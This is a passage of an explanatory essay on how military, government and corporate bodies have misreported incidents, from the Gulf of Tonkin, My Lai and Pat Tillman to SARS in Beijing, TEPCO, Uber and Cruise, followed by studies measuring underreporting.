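Hanyok published his history in a classified journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the researcher Matthew Aid requested its release in April 2004 and alerted the *New York Times* when he learned that senior NSA officials were trying to block it. The newspaper reported that the officials feared comparisons with the intelligence used to justify the Iraq war. The NSA released the article in 2005, 41 years after the event. The U.S. Naval Institute's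 *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) drew on the nearly 200 documents about the affair, including Hanyok's article, that the agency declassified in 2005 and 2006.

### Body counts and My Lai

The ground war in Vietnam had few front lines, so American commanders measured progress partly by the number of enemy dead. Officers' careers depended on the count, and their own units produced it, so Campbell's law would predict distortion. In a later survey, many generals who had served there said that units often inflated the count.

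One rough check on a body count is to compare it with the number of weapons captured. In Operation Speedy Express, which ran in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division claimed 10,899 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons, or one for about every 15 bodies. Officers replied that helicopters and night patrols had done much of the killing, in places where soldiers could not search for weapons. In a report that the Army did not publish, an Army inspector general later estimated that the operation might have killed between 5,000 and 7,000 civilians. If the count included many of them, it was inflated more by recording civilians as enemy dead than by inventing deaths.

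The ratio of reported enemy dead to captured weapons was far worse at My Lai. On 16 March 1968, soldiers of Task Force Barker, a battalion-sized unit, killed several hundred unarmed villagers in Son My, the village that included My Lai. The Army later put the number at 347 or more, and a Vietnamese memorial lists 504 names. The task force reported 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons. Even a staff officer who knew nothing about the killings could have questioned why so few weapons were captured.

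Many people knew more than the report contained. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, had landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and he complained to his superiors the same day. Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report* traces complaints by Thompson and other aviators up to division headquarters. Colonel Henderson, the brigade commander, then looked into the matter himself and reported that artillery and crossfire had accidentally killed about 20 civilians. The summary puts "investigation" in quotation marks in its heading for this inquiry, and it describes suppression of information at company, task force and brigade levels.

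Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier outside this chain, brought the case to light. He had not been at My Lai but had heard about it from men who were, and he wrote to the Secretary of Defense on 29 March 1969. Eight months later, the Army told Lieutenant General William Peers to examine how it had handled the original reports. His *Report of the Department of the Army Review of the Preliminary Investigations* (Peers, 1970), delivered in March 1970, includes Ridenhour's letter. The report confirmed deliberate efforts to conceal the massacre, according to the Museo Reina Sofía's entry on it.

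Officers at each level had their own reasons for not passing the story on, so the cover-up needed no instruction from Washington. The division left the inquiry to Henderson, whose own brigade was under suspicion. A court-martial acquitted him in 1971 of charges arising from the cover-up, so the finding that the institution concealed what happened is firmer than any finding about him personally.

### Two sets of records for Cambodia

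In March 1969, American B-52 bombers began attacking North Vietnamese bases inside Cambodia, which was officially neutral. President Nixon wanted the raids kept secret. The bombers flew 3,875 sorties over the next 14 months in a campaign the military called Operation Menu.

Staff kept two sets of records. Planners filed an ordinary request to strike a target in South Vietnam, near the border. A courier brought the real coordinates to officers at ground radar stations, who guided the bombers to their release points in Cambodia. The officers then destroyed the papers and filed a routine report that the planes had hit the target in South Vietnam. A separate channel carried the true location to the few people cleared to know it.

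The *New York Times* reported the B-52 raids in Cambodia in May 1969, but the government did not confirm them. The Pentagon later gave the Senate Armed Services Committee classified figures that showed no B-52 strikes there before May 1970. The Defense Department acknowledged the bombing in July 1973, after Major Hal Knight, who had supervised one of the radar stations, wrote to a senator about the reports he had falsified.

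Pentagon officials objected to the word "falsified". They considered the dual system a security measure because everyone with a need to know had received accurate reports. This argument has some merit for the officers in the restricted channel, but none for the senators, who had asked for the figures and received false ones. The officials who compiled those figures may have taken them in good faith from the routine records, which shows how a false entry at the recording stage can lead honest people to deceive others later.

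### Pat Tillman

Pat Tillman, who had given up a career in professional football to join the Army Rangers, died in Afghanistan on 22 April 2004. This account follows the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of Matters Related to the Death of Corporal Patrick Tillman*, for which investigators interviewed 106 witnesses.

Tillman's platoon had split into two groups. When enemy fighters ambushed the rear group in a canyon, Tillman took up a position on a ridge to cover its escape. Soldiers in the first vehicle out of the canyon mistook that position for an enemy one and fired on it. They killed Tillman and an Afghan soldier beside him and wounded two other Americans.

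The first casualty report on Tillman listed the cause as enemy fire. This was an honest error at first, because nobody in command suspected otherwise when the report went out. That same night, a soldier who had been next to Tillman told the company's first sergeant what had happened, and the battalion commander knew by about ten the next morning. Under Army rules, the unit should then have changed the "inflicting force" in the record from enemy to unknown. That change would have prompted the Army to tell the family that it was investigating possible friendly fire.

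Nobody corrected the casualty report, because the regimental commander, Colonel Nixon, limited the information to people he thought needed it. He did not include the personnel staff, who had been trained to file this correction. Further casualty reports on 29 April and 7 May still gave enemy fire as the cause. An officer can therefore keep a false entry in place by withholding information, without telling anyone to write one.

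The Army also handled the physical evidence badly. Soldiers destroyed Tillman's uniform and body armour. The first investigator, a captain from his own battalion, did not tell the medical examiners that he suspected friendly fire, even though they had asked about anomalies in the wounds. Neither he nor the second investigator visited the site. Both still concluded within about a month of the death that friendly fire had killed Tillman, but the regiment was less honest with his family.

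Meanwhile, officers were preparing a recommendation that Tillman receive the Silver Star, a medal for gallantry against an enemy. The major who drafted the justification recalled deleting a statement that Tillman had died "by enemy fire". In the remaining text, the fighting at Tillman's position "increased in intensity" and he "was shot and killed" during "the assault". The Department of Defense Inspector General found no direct claim that the enemy had killed him, but judged the text misleading because an uninformed reader would reasonably infer that it had.

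The papers supporting Tillman's citation included two witness statements stamped "original signed", but the soldiers named on them said they had not signed them and pointed out errors in them. Investigators could not determine who had drafted the statements. Staff at a higher headquarters then edited the citation to say that Tillman had inspired his men "while mortally wounded", although his head wounds would have killed him instantly. These last editors were the furthest from the event and would not have known what his wounds were.

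On 29 April, the general commanding the task force warned three senior commanders that an investigation would probably find friendly fire. He wanted them to alert the President and the acting Secretary of the Army, who might otherwise embarrass themselves in speeches. The acting Secretary approved the medal the same day without knowing that friendly fire was suspected.

One of the three commanders, Lieutenant General Kensinger, represented the Army at Tillman's memorial service on 3 May and did not tell the family about the possible friendly fire. He later testified that he first heard of it the night before the service. But an officer on his staff recalled handing him the warning on 30 April and watching him read it, and his deputy recalled telling him before that. The Department of Defense Inspector General concluded that Kensinger's testimony was misleading. Tillman's widow learned of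 the friendly fire 35 days after his death.

The Inspector General distinguished among those who had kept silent. Nixon said he had wanted to give the family a complete account before the press obtained a partial one. Investigators found too little evidence of an improper motive, partly because he had promptly told his superiors and had ordered a second inquiry when the first seemed inadequate. They still held him accountable for the delay because the rules applied regardless of his intentions.

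The acting Secretary then told a senior general to review the conduct of the officers named in the report (Boyce, 2007, *Army Acts on Inspector General Recommendations Involving Cpl. Tillman Death Investigation*). A House committee held its own inquiry and published it as *House Report 110-858* (U.S. House of Representatives). The Army also changed its procedure so that nobody can approve a posthumous medal for valour while a friendly-fire investigation is open.

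### Central Command and Islamic State

Unlike in the Tillman case, investigators could not point to particular false sentences at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign against Islamic State. The Washington Times (2017) traced the inquiry to complaints in 2015 by two whistleblowers in CENTCOM's intelligence directorate. In *Statement of Glenn A. Fine*, Fine (2017) told Congress of the allegation that senior officials had falsified, distorted, delayed or suppressed intelligence. The complainants believed the aim was to make the campaign look more successful than it was.

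Fine, the Pentagon's acting inspector general, assigned 30 staff to the case, and they interviewed 120 witnesses, according to Cronk's *DoD Investigation Finds No Evidence of False Intelligence Reporting*. The Department of Defense Inspector General's resulting *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) did not substantiate the charge. Very few witnesses alleged outright falsification. In testimony quoted by Courthouse News, Fine said that those witnesses had not identified any product containing false facts or analysis, and that his investigators had not found one either.

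But the inquiry found that about half of the analysts believed their superiors were distorting intelligence. International Business Times (2017) reported that investigators interviewed 82 analysts. Government Executive's *Pentagon Watchdog Clears CENTCOM Intel Officers of ‘Cooking the Books’* (2017) quoted one of the investigators' 29 recommendations, which was to consider anonymous channels through which analysts could raise concerns.

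A Joint Task Force of House Republicans had earlier reported that management changes from mid-2014 led CENTCOM to issue products at odds with the judgements of many of its senior analysts. The two findings are compatible, although they look opposed. Suppose an analyst writes that an Iraqi brigade is unlikely to hold a town, and a manager changes this to "faces challenges in holding" it. The new sentence isn't false, so a search for false statements would miss it. But such edits, repeated across hundreds of reports, could make a failing campaign look merely difficult.

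The edits could also have been justified, since analysts can be too pessimistic and correcting them is part of a manager's job. Settling the question would require comparing the drafts and the final versions with what happened on the battlefield, to see whether the edits consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Without that comparison, deliberate distortion remains an allegation, although it is well established that many of the analysts believed it.

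### Counting the dead from air strikes

Outsiders rarely check a whole series of military reports on the ground, but they did so in the same campaign. By late 2017 the American-led coalition had carried out more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, and it acknowledged that 89 of them, or one in 157, had killed civilians.

For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal tested the coalition's reported rate of strikes that killed civilians by visiting the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq. Their main sample was 103 strikes in the centre of Qaiyara, the smaller town of Shura, and a district of eastern Mosul, all of which Islamic State had held. They interviewed witnesses and local officials, examined bomb fragments and studied satellite images. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, about 31 times the rate the coalition reported.

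The sample came from three populated places, so it would have missed strikes on desert roads and oil wells, where civilians are less likely to die. Witnesses might mistake an Iraqi aircraft for a coalition one. The coalition could also record several bombs on neighbouring buildings as a single strike, which makes it harder to compare the two rates. The 103 strikes were not a random sample of all strikes. If they had been, the margin of error would run from about 14% to 29%.

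The official figure remains hard to believe even if the sample was not typical. One in five of the 103 strikes in the sample is about 21 deadly strikes, almost a quarter of the number the coalition acknowledged in all of Iraq. Yet the places sampled accounted for less than 1% of the coalition's strikes. Either the sample happened to cover three of the worst places in the country, or the coalition was missing a great many deaths.

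The coalition seems to have failed mostly by not detecting civilian casualties. It assessed strikes mainly from aerial video, which does not show people inside buildings. In 2015 it posted footage of a strike near Mosul and described it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The buildings were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother, and the strike killed four members of their family. Detection also depends on effort, and the coalition seldom sent investigators to interview survivors, although two reporters managed to do so during the war.

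The American military publicly defended a drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 despite receiving evidence of civilian deaths. American officers believed they were following an Islamic State bomber's car. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and the missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The military announced that it had stopped an imminent threat and cited "significant secondary explosions" as proof that the car had contained explosives. Three days later, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs called the attack a "righteous strike".

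The *New York Times* traced Ahmadi's movements that day through security-camera footage and interviews, and published its findings on 10 September. A week later, the head of Central Command admitted that the strike had been a mistake. After an inquiry, the Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law.

That explains the strike better than it explains the statements that followed. Documents the newspaper later obtained through a lawsuit show that analysts suspected civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and assessed within hours that three children were dead. The generals who defended the strike may not have seen this assessment, but the military had information it could readily have checked before defending the strike in public.

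### The dispute over Iran

On 22 June 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Within hours, President Trump announced that the strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's main enrichment facilities. Nobody could have known this yet, because the sites included halls deep underground and analysts had barely begun to assess the damage.

Within days, news organisations reported on a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which had concluded with low confidence that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only months. The White House confirmed that the assessment existed but called its conclusion wrong. The CIA director then said new intelligence pointed to severe damage that would take years to repair. In early July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years. In August the Defense Secretary dismissed the head of the Defense Intelligence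 Agency.

The President claimed certainty before the evidence could support it, and American agencies gave different estimates afterwards. Critics alleged that the dismissal was punishment for the unwelcome assessment, but the Pentagon gave no detailed reason. No one has shown that an official altered an intelligence report to fit the President's claim. The low-confidence estimate may have been wrong, as first estimates often are. The danger is that analysts may have concluded that unwelcome assessments can be punished, which, as at CENTCOM, would leave little trace in any document.

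### Orders, anticipation and poor information

| Case | Stage at which the report failed | What the evidence suggests about the cause | Who exposed or corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin | Drafting | Honest error, then selection by people who knew what their superiors believed | A historian inside the agency and an outside researcher |
| Body counts | Classification | Pressure to meet a measure of success | Reporters and Army inspectors |
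| My Lai | Recording and sign-off | Self-protection at several levels | A former soldier |
| Cambodia | Recording | Orders from above | An officer who had falsified reports |
| Tillman | Classification and sign-off | A commander's decision to withhold information | The Army's own investigators |
| CENTCOM | None proven | Disputed | Two whistleblowers brought the complaint |
| Air strikes in Iraq | Detection | Poor information and little effort to improve it | Two reporters |
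| Kabul | Release | Poor information, then slow correction | Reporters |
| Iran | Unresolved | A public claim that came before the evidence | A leak revealed the disagreement |

Only the Cambodian bombing involved a documented system for making false entries. This is partly because secret raids by heavy bombers needed many people to cooperate, and those people needed instructions, whereas an analyst can leave out 53 inconvenient documents without help.

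The Gulf of Tonkin report, the Kabul report and the first report of Tillman's death all began with poor information. In each case, someone in the organisation had better information within a day. Herrick had doubts about the Tonkin report, a soldier had seen who was shooting at Tillman, and analysts had recognised children among the dead in Kabul. Better sensors would not have helped much at that point. The organisations lacked a way to get the correction to the people still repeating the first account, and those people had no reason to welcome it.

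The time taken to correct the record seems to have shortened, from 41 years for the Gulf of Tonkin and four years for Cambodia to 35 days for the account given to Tillman's widow and 19 days for Kabul. Security cameras and reporters on the scene probably helped. But the table includes only false reports that have been exposed, so it omits any recent ones that will take decades to come out.

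## Civilian agencies and companies that misreported incidents

Civilian organisations usually have to account for an incident to an outside body, such as a regulator or an international agency. In the five cases below, two from government and three from business, official findings, court records or a commissioned inquiry show much of what the organisation knew when it reported.

### SARS in Beijing, 2003

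Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a new virus, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and reached Beijing by March 2003. On 3 April, the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths. He said SARS was under effective control and that China was safe to visit.

The official count of SARS cases in Beijing left out patients in military hospitals, which did not report to the city's health authorities. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired army surgeon, knew from colleagues that one military hospital alone had 60 SARS patients. He wrote to two television stations, which did not broadcast his letter, and *Time* magazine published his account on 8 April. A World Health Organization team then visited military hospitals and estimated that Beijing had 100 to 200 cases, while the official figure was 37. Hospital staff told *Time*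 that managers had hidden patients from the team, in some cases by driving them around in ambulances, but this remains an allegation.

On 20 April, the government raised Beijing's total to 339 confirmed cases, and Zhang and the city's mayor lost their posts. The deputy health minister who announced the new figure blamed poor coordination among hospitals that answered to the city, to ministries or to the army. That could explain why Zhang lacked an accurate total, but not why he declared the outbreak under control without one. The law also discouraged disclosure, because infectious disease outbreaks were state secrets until the ministry announced them. Jiang alleged that the ministry had told hospital leaders in March to keep quiet while the national parliament was meeting.

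The outbreak led WHO's member states to adopt new International Health Regulations in 2005, which took effect in 2007. The old regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and WHO depended on governments to notify it. The new ones require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. Article 9 lets WHO use reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. When WHO asks a government to verify such a report, Article 10 requires at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses to cooperate, WHO may share the information it has with other countries when the risk justifies it.

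These rules make concealment less useful because a government no longer controls whether WHO can act on the news. Another article limits the travel and trade restrictions that other countries may impose, which should reduce the harm a country suffers for reporting honestly. But WHO cannot fine a government or enter a country uninvited. When it asked China on 1 January 2020 to verify reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, officials replied two days later, after the deadline. WHO had learned of the outbreak from public sources, as the new rules were meant to allow, but still needed China to supply the details.

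### Dallas/Fort Worth, 2005–2007

Controllers at the radar facility that guides aircraft into and out of Dallas/Fort Worth generally had to keep them three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The FAA recorded an operational error when a controller let two aircraft get too close, and a pilot deviation when a pilot didn't follow an instruction. Because the FAA employed the controllers as well as regulating the airlines, classifying an event as a pilot deviation rather than an operational error would shift the blame away from its own staff.

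Managers at the facility recorded many of the controllers' errors as pilot deviations or decided that no reportable event had occurred. Anne Whiteman, a controller there, reported this to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives disclosures from government employees. The Transportation Department's Inspector General then investigated and reported in 2008 that managers had intentionally misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007.

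This was the second such finding. After an earlier complaint by Whiteman, investigators had found that the facility was failing to report errors, and the FAA had promised to supervise it more closely. The managers seem to have responded by changing how they hid errors. An auditor looking for missing entries would not have found the relabelled ones without replaying the radar data.

The FAA accepted the 2008 findings and removed the facility's two top managers from their positions. It treated the problem mainly as misconduct by local management, but it also said that staff who classify errors would no longer report to the managers whose facilities they assess. This change suggests a wider cause, which is that the FAA had targets for reducing serious operational errors and let the people judged by the error count decide which errors to include.

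### TEPCO, 2002

In 1989, Kei Sugaoka, a General Electric inspector, found cracks in a steam dryer at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Sugaoka later said that TEPCO had the cracks edited out of the inspection video, and the company did not disclose them to the government in its records.

In 2000 he wrote to Japan's trade ministry, which then regulated reactors. The inquiry took two years, during which it passed to a new agency within the ministry. Officials also told TEPCO his name, which gave other potential informants reason to fear that the government might expose them too. The investigation made little progress until General Electric cooperated and disclosed other suspect records.

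In August 2002, the agency and TEPCO announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection or repair records, involving 13 reactors at three plants. Some concerned cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the reactor core. Later inquiries confirmed falsification in some cases and cleared others. A separate inquiry found that workers at Fukushima Daiichi had secretly pumped air into a containment vessel in 1991 and 1992 so that it would pass a leak test. This deception was more dangerous than an unreported crack in a dryer, because containment is the barrier that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident.

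TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. The ministry disciplined officials over the affair. TEPCO explained that its engineers had become so confident in their knowledge that they thought they didn't need to report a fault if they judged the reactor safe. They also worried that reporting would prolong a shutdown. The engineers had some cause for complaint, because Japanese rules set no clear standard for how much cracking an operating reactor could tolerate.

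Normalization of deviance could therefore explain why they accepted the cracks, but it can't easily explain the leak test, because people who believe a vessel meets the standard have no reason to secretly pump air into it. The 2002 disclosures were incomplete. In 2007, TEPCO admitted to about 200 more instances of falsified data from earlier decades. It also disclosed that control rods had slipped out of a Fukushima reactor in 1978, causing an unintended nuclear reaction that lasted more than seven hours.

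### Uber, 2016

In November 2016, two hackers told Uber they had obtained its data. They had used stolen credentials to find a key to the company's cloud storage and downloaded records of about 57 million riders and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Ten days earlier, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified under oath to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was investigating a similar breach from 2014.

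Uber did not report the new breach to the FTC or to the people affected. Sullivan's team made a $100,000 extortion payment to the hackers through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally paid researchers no more than $10,000 for reporting security flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they had not taken or stored any data.

Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in 2017. Sullivan sent him a summary of the incident after removing statements that the hackers had taken data, according to evidence at Sullivan's trial. Khosrowshahi's management investigated further, dismissed Sullivan and announced the breach that November. Khosrowshahi said it should not have happened and that he would make no excuses for it. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle the states' claims. In 2022 it admitted the concealment in an agreement under which federal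 prosecutors did not charge the company.

In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing a felony). He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. He argued that the previous chief executive and a company lawyer had known about the payment, that disclosure was the legal department's responsibility, and that his team had protected customers by getting the hackers to delete the data. But Uber's lawyers on the FTC case had not known about the breach.

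On appeal, Sullivan argued that the confidentiality agreement had retroactively authorised the hackers' access, so there was no felony to conceal. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld both convictions. If the argument had succeeded, any company could have retroactively authorised a data theft by paying the thief to sign an agreement. The prosecution also held the person who decided to conceal the breach responsible, which a fine on the company would not have done.

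### Cruise, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing, threw her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

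Much of the evidence about Cruise's response comes from a report that the company commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors.

Early news stories blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan. Executives had a 14-second video that disproved this account, and they concentrated on correcting it. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman. The team did not yet know that the car had dragged her, so the statement was at first an honest error.

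At 3:45 a.m., an engineer wrote in the incident chat that the car had moved again with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. The leaders decided to leave Cruise's public statement unchanged. Staff kept telling reporters about the "complete stop" into the afternoon, although senior communications staff now knew it was untrue. The head of communications thought the company was not obliged to share anything with the press. Cruise kept the claim in its briefing notes until 13 October.

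Cruise planned to show government officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, but to discuss the dragging only if they asked.

| Audience on 3 October | Video | What Cruise said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip ending at or just before the car's impact | That the car had stopped immediately |
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
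| NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator | The video cut out before the car moved again, but Cruise sent a full copy that afternoon | Nothing |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed | Nothing explicit |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | None; Cruise's employee says he offered it, and the commission's analyst denies this | Nothing |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times and without interruption | Confirmed it when they asked |

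Before the NHTSA meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to a colleague's notes. The team prepared an answer in case the regulators raised it. When the video failed, nobody described what the regulators had missed. Some attendees recalled the engineer saying, or agreeing, that the last thing anyone would want to do was move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but the regulators could have concluded that the car had stayed still.

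The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day for a meeting, arranged before the crash, about expanding the fleet. DMV officials later said the video they saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present believed they had played the full video, but one remembered it as the officials did, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer could not establish which version was played. Even if the full video played, some officials may have looked away in shock. According to second-hand accounts, an employee who attended said afterwards that "we dodged a bullet".

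The written reports are clearer evidence because they did not depend on an internet connection. NHTSA's form requires a description of events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report on 3 October. He sent it for approval to lawyers who did know, including the deputy general counsel, and nobody discussed adding the dragging. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the woman's condition. One replied that there was no news, meaning about her condition, and the paralegal filed the old description again and stated that there were no updates.

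Some employees said they thought the form asked only about the collision itself. In late October, a company lawyer drafted a similar explanation for staff, adding that Cruise had already shown NHTSA the full video at their meeting. On the day of that meeting, the lawyer had told a colleague that the video cut out before the car moved again. Cruise did not use the draft, but its chief executive wrote in a blog post on 24 October that the company had proactively shared the full video with regulators. Cruise corrected its NHTSA report on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

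By then the omission was public, because *Forbes* had published a San Francisco politician's account of the dragging on 6 October. The DMV learned of the car's second movement from another government agency. NHTSA discovered that the crash reports were incomplete when it watched the video it had requested. Cruise had given different audiences different amounts of information, so it depended on them not sharing what they knew with each other.

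The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Cruise recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles and later cut its workforce by 24%. SFist (2024) reported that Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million and that state regulators had rejected calls for an independent investigation.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

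Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. The best argument for this view is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and answered the city officials' questions about it, which a company determined to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do.

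But the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. GM had influenced the correction in November, so this omission leaves a gap in the evidence about who decided what. Several people who had been at the scene were also unavailable, some because they did not want to talk after Cruise laid them off.

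Federal prosecutors went further than Quinn Emanuel in November 2024. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, announced that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years while the company carried out a safety compliance programme.

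The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, but they concern somewhat different conduct. Quinn Emanuel looked at all of Cruise's dealings with officials and relied heavily on its attempts to show the video. The criminal charge concerned a written report, which omitted the dragging whether or not a video played. A company may also admit intent in order to avoid a trial, and the prosecutors' announcement did not say which employee had that intent. The omission is proven, and Cruise has accepted criminal responsibility for it, but the public evidence doesn't show who, if anyone, decided to leave the dragging out of the report.

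The other penalties were small. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and report regularly on its operations. It had also amended reports on four other, less serious crashes after reviewing its past filings. CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) had opened the utilities commission's own case, accusing Cruise of providing incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 to settle. A judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the details. Cruise eventually paid the $112,500, which was the maximum the commission could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024).

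The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the reported settlement with the injured woman. Fines that small would do little to meet the deterrence condition for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permit and regulators' trust harmed Cruise much more. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand in a competitive market, so the concealment was probably only part of the reason.

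### Political and commercial pressure compared

In all five cases, someone inside or working for the organisation had accurate information that did not appear in the first report. The officials in Beijing and the lawyers in San Francisco both said this happened because different parts of the organisation had failed to share what they knew. This is often true of large organisations and hard to disprove.

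The main errors in these cases all made the organisation look better than it was. If poor coordination were the only cause, some reports should have made it look worse. This evidence isn't conclusive, because all five cases are known for misreporting. Cruise also sent NHTSA the video, which counts against a simple plan of concealment.

The managers at Dallas/Fort Worth and Uber's security team both used misclassification to keep a record of an event without facing its consequences.

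Political pressure was strongest in Beijing, where the state ran the hospitals, supervised the press and decided when to disclose an outbreak. No domestic regulator could contradict the minister. The leadership above him corrected the figure after foreign publicity and WHO's visit had made it untenable, and he lost his office. The pressure at Dallas/Fort Worth was more bureaucratic. The managers' performance looked better when pilots were blamed, though the managers faced no voters or shareholders.

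The companies had more specific things to lose. TEPCO's engineers wanted to avoid longer shutdowns, Uber was already under investigation for an earlier breach, and Cruise wanted permission to run more cars. They also faced regulators who could demand records, although that power helped only when the regulators used it. TEPCO's regulator belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it told TEPCO who had accused the company. Political support for nuclear power therefore added to the commercial pressure, and the Japanese public had to rely on a former employee of a foreign contractor to expose what the regulator had missed.

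## How common misreporting is, from record comparisons and surveys

Because exposed cases cannot show how common misreporting is, researchers have tried to estimate it by comparing a whole series of reports with an independent record or an expected pattern, or by asking the people who write the reports. Comparisons can measure a gap between reports and events, and the writers' answers can help explain it.

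### Death counts that stop at the limit

In 2004, China's central government began giving each province "death ceilings" for different categories of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) compared provinces' reported deaths with these ceilings.

Fisman and Wang had no second count of the deaths, so they looked at the pattern of the reports. If a province with a ceiling of 200 deaths reports honestly, it is about as likely to record 202 as 198, because nobody can control accidents that finely. A smooth pattern might put about 25 reports just below their ceilings and 25 just above. If 40 fall just below and 10 just above, something has moved roughly 15 reports across the line. Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accident and took it as a sign of manipulation.

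Officials could also have produced a break without misreporting. A governor who sees 195 recorded deaths in November can close dangerous mines until the new year, which saves lives and keeps the province under its ceiling. Monthly figures would help distinguish the two explanations, since deaths that officials held back in December should appear in the January count.

Even if every such report was false, the break is weak evidence of how many deaths officials hid. Changing 203 deaths to 199 hides only 2% of them. A province that hides half its deaths and finishes far below its ceiling adds nothing to the break. The result is therefore better evidence that officials respond to a target, as Campbell's law predicts, than that the totals are badly wrong.

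The programme may also have made people safer. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives, although better concealment could explain part of that decline. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman said that anyone designing incentives for safety inspectors has to anticipate both safety improvements and concealment.

### Hospital reports checked against medical charts

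The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) could compare incident reports with medical charts. Hospital staff keep charts to treat patients and bill for their care, so the charts can contain evidence of a harmful event even if nobody files an incident report.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008, all on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Coders and nurses screened the records for warning signs, such as a diagnosis that was absent on admission. Physicians then reviewed the 420 flagged cases and found 302 harmful events. Investigators described each event to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had captured 40 (14%).

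In the filter model of workplace injuries, only some cases are reported, and those are more severe than the rest. Hospital staff also reported only some incidents, but the reported ones were not more severe. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, and the unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding after blood-thinning drugs. The worst incidents may therefore be no easier to find in a reporting system than the mild ones.

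The investigators asked administrators why each of the other 86% of events was missing. For 62% of all events, administrators thought staff had not seen anything reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. The missing reports therefore don't show that staff concealed the events. These events fall between under-detection and misclassification, since a nurse may have treated bleeding without thinking of it as an incident. None of the hospitals where the investigators interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report.

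The remaining 25% were events of a kind that staff usually reported. Administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. But administrators have an interest in blaming confusion rather than fear of punishment, and the investigators did not ask the nurses why the events went unreported.

Hospitals may also have held reports that they did not hand over. The request came two years after the events, and some hospitals may have worried about liability. The true capture rate could therefore be higher than 14%.

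HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* again found that staff often did not count an event as harm because their hospitals defined harm narrowly. Hospitals missed 49% of the 266 events for which they responded, and the investigators could not classify another 16%, according to figures in Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

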